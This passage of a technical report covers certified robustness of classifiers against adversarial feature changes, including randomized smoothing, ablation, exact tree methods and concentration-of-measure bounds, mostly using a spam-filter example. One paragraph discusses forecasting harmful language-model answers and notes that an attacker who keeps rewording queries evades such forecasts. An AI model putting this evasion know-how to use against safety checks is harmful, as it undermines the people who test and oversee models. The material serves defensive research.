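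Decision trees are an extreme example because their output changes only at thresholds. Random points almost never land exactly on a threshold, so every measured slope is zero and the estimated safe distance is infinite, even for an input right next to a threshold (derived here). Weng and colleagues responded with an extension that replaces such steps with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. This fixes known cases of masking, but the result is still an estimate.

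*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar extrapolation for a different purpose, to forecast the risk of harmful answers when a language model is widely used. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before millions of people use it. If no test query produces a harmful answer, counting gives only the bound of 3/n. The paper instead estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each query, even when it is too small for the answer to appear in testing. The highest of these probabilities rise steadily as the number of queries grows. Fitting this trend gives a forecast of the highest probability in a set of up to 1,000 times as many queries.

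Unlike the CLEVER score, such a forecast is easy to check, because the developer can run the larger set of queries and compare. The method also suits ordinary use, since ordinary users send something like a random sample of queries. But an attacker who keeps rewording a query until it works isn't drawing from that sample, so a forecast based on ordinary queries can be far too low for the queries the attacker finds.

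## When flip frequencies do give a guarantee

Random tests can't rule out an attack on a fixed classifier, because the attacker may know of a change that the tests missed. But they can support a guarantee if the classifier decides by a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. Changing a few features can shift the vote share by only a limited amount, so it can't overturn a large enough majority.

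This method is called randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) credits the idea to Lecuyer and colleagues, who used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2019 paper proved the first tight guarantee, but it applies to bell-curve noise and to changes measured by straight-line distance. Protecting against an attacker who changes a few features by any amount requires a different kind of random alteration.

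### Hiding most of the features

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proposed hiding features at random. For each vote, the method keeps k of the d features, chosen at random, hides the rest and passes the result to a base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to output in such a vote.

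Suppose an attacker changes ρ features. To see how many votes this can affect, compare the original and the altered input using the same random subset for both. If the subset contains none of the changed features, the base classifier gets identical data and votes the same way. The share of votes that can change is therefore at most

Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With two classes, the label is safe if its share of the votes exceeds 1/2 + Δ.

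The critical-count theorem of Yang and Chen uses the same idea, but it adds up the votes that each feature can affect. The table, computed for this report, compares the two approaches for 57 features, as in Spambase, with five visible in each vote.

| Features changed | Share needed, each vote counted once | Share needed, counts added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.675 |
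| 4 | 0.815 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.879 | 0.939 |
| 6 | 0.939 | impossible |
| 7 | 0.994 | impossible |
| 8 | impossible | impossible |

Each feature is visible in 8.8% of the votes, so the counts for six features add up to 52.6%, more than can change without overturning even a unanimous result. But some subsets contain two or more of the six features, so only 43.9% of the votes are affected. Counting each affected vote only once accounts for the entire increase in the guarantee from five changes to seven.

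Eleven models with separate sets of five features would also withstand at most five changes (computed here). In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, separate sets still gave larger guarantees than hiding random features, probably because a model trained on one fixed set of features makes fewer mistakes than one that must handle any random selection. A defender can use the formula to calculate the guarantee for a given majority, but not to predict how large the majority will be.

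### The loss of accuracy

If k is small, an attacker can affect fewer votes, but each vote is based on less information. With 57 features and only one visible, a unanimous vote would certify the label against changes to any 28 features; with ten visible, it would certify it against changes to any three (computed here). But hardly any email would get a unanimous vote if each vote were based on one random feature.

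Levine and Feizi tried different values of k on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. An image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong counts as having no certificate.

| Visible pixels | Accuracy without attack | Median certified number of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

An ordinary network labels 99.1% of these images correctly, so getting the best certificate lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The loss is much larger on more complicated images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.3% with a median certificate of seven pixels, and on ImageNet it fell from about 76% to 61% with a median of 16.

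Levine and Feizi also attacked the smoothed MNIST classifier. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. They tested only 275 images, and the attack used only the classifier's output, so a better attack might need far fewer pixels. Some of the gap between the certified 8 pixels and the attack's 31 comes from the method itself, because with 45 visible pixels even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11 changes (computed here).

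The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. A defender with a random forest can't use it to prove anything about the forest itself. They would have to replace the forest with the smoothed classifier, accept its error rate and run the base classifier thousands of times per email.

The base classifier also has to distinguish a hidden feature from a zero, because a zero can carry information, such as the absence of a word. Levine and Feizi gave hidden pixels a separate code. When they used the average pixel value instead, the median certificate on MNIST fell only from eight pixels to seven.

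### Certificates from a sample of votes

The defender usually can't try every subset because there are too many, so they estimate the vote share from a sample, using the same kind of confidence bound as for flip probabilities. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 votes to find the leading label and another 10,000 to bound its share with 95% confidence.

In the example with 57 features, 100 unanimous votes show with 95% confidence that the true share is above 97.0%, enough to certify six changes. Certifying seven takes about 500 unanimous votes. There are only 4,187,106 ways to choose five features from 57, so a defender with a very fast base classifier could try them all and wouldn't need a confidence level. All these figures were computed here.

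The 95% confidence level applies to each input separately, so up to one certificate in 20 could be wrong. Levine and Feizi repeated the certification on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, and the median certificates stayed the same.

Sampling can also change the decision itself. The certificate guarantees that the correct label's true share stays above one half, but a random sample of votes can still favour the wrong label. If an attack reduces the true share for spam to 51%, a sample of 10,000 votes will favour "not spam" about 2% of the time (computed here), and a spammer can keep resending the email until one gets through. Levine and Feizi's classifier therefore abstains when the vote is too close, though a mail filter would still need a rule for where to put those emails.

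### Random replacement and the worst possible classifier

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) replace features with random values instead of hiding them. Each feature keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes one of the other possible values. To certify an input, they calculate the worst that any classifier with the same vote share could do after the attack.

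Suppose each random copy keeps each yes/no feature's value with probability 0.8, spam gets 90% of the votes, and the attacker flips one feature. Before the attack, 80% of the copies have the original value of that feature; afterwards, only 20% do. The worst possible classifier votes "spam" on all the copies with the original value, which contribute 80 percentage points before the attack but only 20 afterwards. The other 10 points must come from copies with the opposite value, which are four times as common after the attack and so contribute 40 points. Spam therefore keeps at least 60% of the votes, and the label doesn't change. The same calculation shows that any share above 87.5% certifies the label against one flip.

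A cruder method is to subtract the largest possible shift in probability, 60 points, which would leave only 30% and certify nothing (both calculations are ours).

With two classes, the bound by Lee and colleagues is the best possible without knowing more about the classifier. But the bound assumes the worst possible classifier, and real classifiers are rarely that bad. Lee and colleagues certified 92.1% of black-and-white MNIST images against a change to one pixel, and an exhaustive search showed that the true figure was 95.4%. For two pixels, they certified 77.4%, and the true figure was 92.6%.

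Hiding features still gave larger certificates, with a median of eight pixels instead of four on MNIST and 16 instead of one on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi explain that a base classifier can see which features are hidden, but can't tell which values are random replacements. They estimate that, for images the size of ImageNet's, a copy with hidden features carries more than twice as much information about the original as a copy with random replacements. The estimate assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is false for photographs, but the explanation seems plausible.

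### Exact calculations for trees and stumps

For simple classifiers, a program can calculate exactly the vote share after the worst attack. Lee and colleagues do this for decision trees with yes/no features, provided each feature appears at most once in the whole tree.

Take a tree that labels an email spam if it contains "remove" or, failing that, a dollar sign. If an email contains both and each feature keeps its value with probability 0.8, the share of spam votes is

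0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

Deleting either one lowers the share to 0.84, and deleting both lowers it to 0.36. No single change therefore alters the label, but at least one pair of changes does (computed here). In a larger tree, changes in the left branch don't affect the right branch because the two have no features in common, so the program can start at the leaves and work upwards, recording the worst result at each node for each number of changes.

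Lee and colleagues tested this on a set of molecules described by 1,024 yes/no features. The exact vote share after an attack differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two. Changing one feature was always enough to push an ordinary tree's score for a positive molecule to zero. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust. However, the method lets a tree use each feature only once, which excludes most useful trees, and it doesn't cover forests.

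Since 2022, an exact method has also existed for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. It groups the stumps by feature, so if the random alterations of the features are independent, the groups' outputs are too. A program can then add one group at a time and track the probability of every possible total. For instance, if three stumps test different words and each votes "spam" with probability 0.8, the majority votes "spam" with probability 0.896. If the spammer deletes one of the words, this falls to 0.704, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.584 (computed here).

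This calculation needs no sampling or confidence level. The method certifies how far the attacker can move the numerical values in total and how many categorical features the attacker can change.

A defender who only cares about the number of changed features doesn't need to smooth a stump ensemble. The output is a sum with one term per feature, so the attacker does best by changing the features that can lower the sum the most. Sorting the features by this amount gives the minimum number of changes needed for evasion (derived here). However, stumps can't represent rules in which features interact, such as the filter that compares the languages of the subject line and the body.

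### Certifying the original network

Researchers have also made progress on verifying ordinary neural networks directly, without a vote. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no change to a given number of pixels can alter a network's answer. Checking each set of pixels separately is impractical, because an image with 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

The program replaces the network with simpler linear bounds. The worst attack on a linear function is easy to find, because it changes the pixels that contribute most. If the resulting bound is too loose to prove that the image is safe, the program splits the problem into cases by where some of the changed pixels lie, and bounds each case separately. It passes any unresolved cases to an exact solver.

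Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, mostly on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They first discarded images with a known successful attack. For five changed pixels, the program verified 641 of the remaining 740 cases, while the best earlier tool verified 375. For six pixels, it verified 57% (computed here).

Including the discarded images changes the figures. The 11 networks tested with five pixels had labelled 1,058 images correctly. The program proved 61% of these safe, known attacks succeeded on 30%, and only 9% remained undecided (computed here).

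For the most robust of the digit networks, the program verified 55 of 100 images against six changed pixels. This is not far from the median of eight pixels that Levine and Feizi certified, and the network needs only one evaluation per image. But these networks are small, and the program had up to half an hour for most images. Deng and colleagues tested two networks, their largest and the only one for colour photographs, on only ten images each, with at most three changed pixels.

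### A limit from the error rate

The frequency of errors also leads to a theorem, but this one limits how robust a classifier can be. Suppose an input has n independent features and a classifier mislabels a share ε of all inputs. Then the average number of changes needed to reach a mislabelled input is at most

√( (n/2) · ln(1/ε) )

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) give a short proof in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Let D(x) be the number of changes from input x to the nearest mislabelled input, and let a be its average. Changing one feature changes D by at most 1. By McDiarmid's inequality, if the n features are independent, D falls b or more below its average with probability at most exp(−2b²/n). Mislabelled inputs make up a share ε of all inputs and have D = 0, so setting b = a gives ε ≤ exp(−2a²/n). Solving for a gives the bound a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2).

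With 57 features and an error rate of 1%, the average is at most 11.5 changes. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% raises the limit only to 16.2 (both computed here). This is due to concentration of measure, which means that with many independent features, most inputs are close to any set that isn't extremely rare.

Some classifiers come fairly near the limit. Suppose each of 57 features is present half the time and a filter errs only when at least 38 are present. Its error rate is 0.8%, and inputs are on average 9.5 changes away from an error, compared with a limit of 11.7 (computed here).

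But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of changes an attacker needs, so a low error rate doesn't show that a filter is hard to evade. For example, with 63 yes/no features, errors arranged as a Hamming code make up only 1/64 of all inputs, yet every other input is exactly one change away from an error. The theorem's bound in this case is 11.4 changes, while the attacker needs one (computed here).

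The nearest error may also be useless to a spammer, for example if it is a legitimate email that the filter blocks. The theorem holds for any set of inputs, so a defender can instead apply it to all emails labelled legitimate. If these make up 60% of the mail, the average distance to them is at most 3.8 changes. Emails that already have this label contribute nothing to the average, so the average for emails labelled spam is at most 3.8/0.4, or 9.5 changes (derived here). No training method could make evasion require more changes than this on average, though the altered email might no longer advertise anything.

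All this depends on the features being independent, and words in emails are not. In the extreme case where all 57 features always have the same value, only two emails are possible, and they are 57 changes apart. If both are equally common and the filter misclassifies one, the average distance from an email to the misclassified one is 28.5 changes, while the formula would give a limit of 4.4 (computed here).

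Earlier papers from 2018 proved similar limits for particular kinds of data, including uniformly random yes/no features. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended them to a much wider class of data. They use the bound on the average for attacks that alter training data, but the mathematics is the same for evasion attacks. They also apply a related inequality that covers nearly all inputs instead of the average one. With 57 independent features and a 1% error rate, it implies that an attacker who can make 21 changes can reach an error from at least 95% of inputs (computed here).

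These results show that nearby errors exist, but not that an attacker can find them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) closes much of this gap with an attack whose running time is polynomial in the number of features, provided that errors aren't extremely rare.
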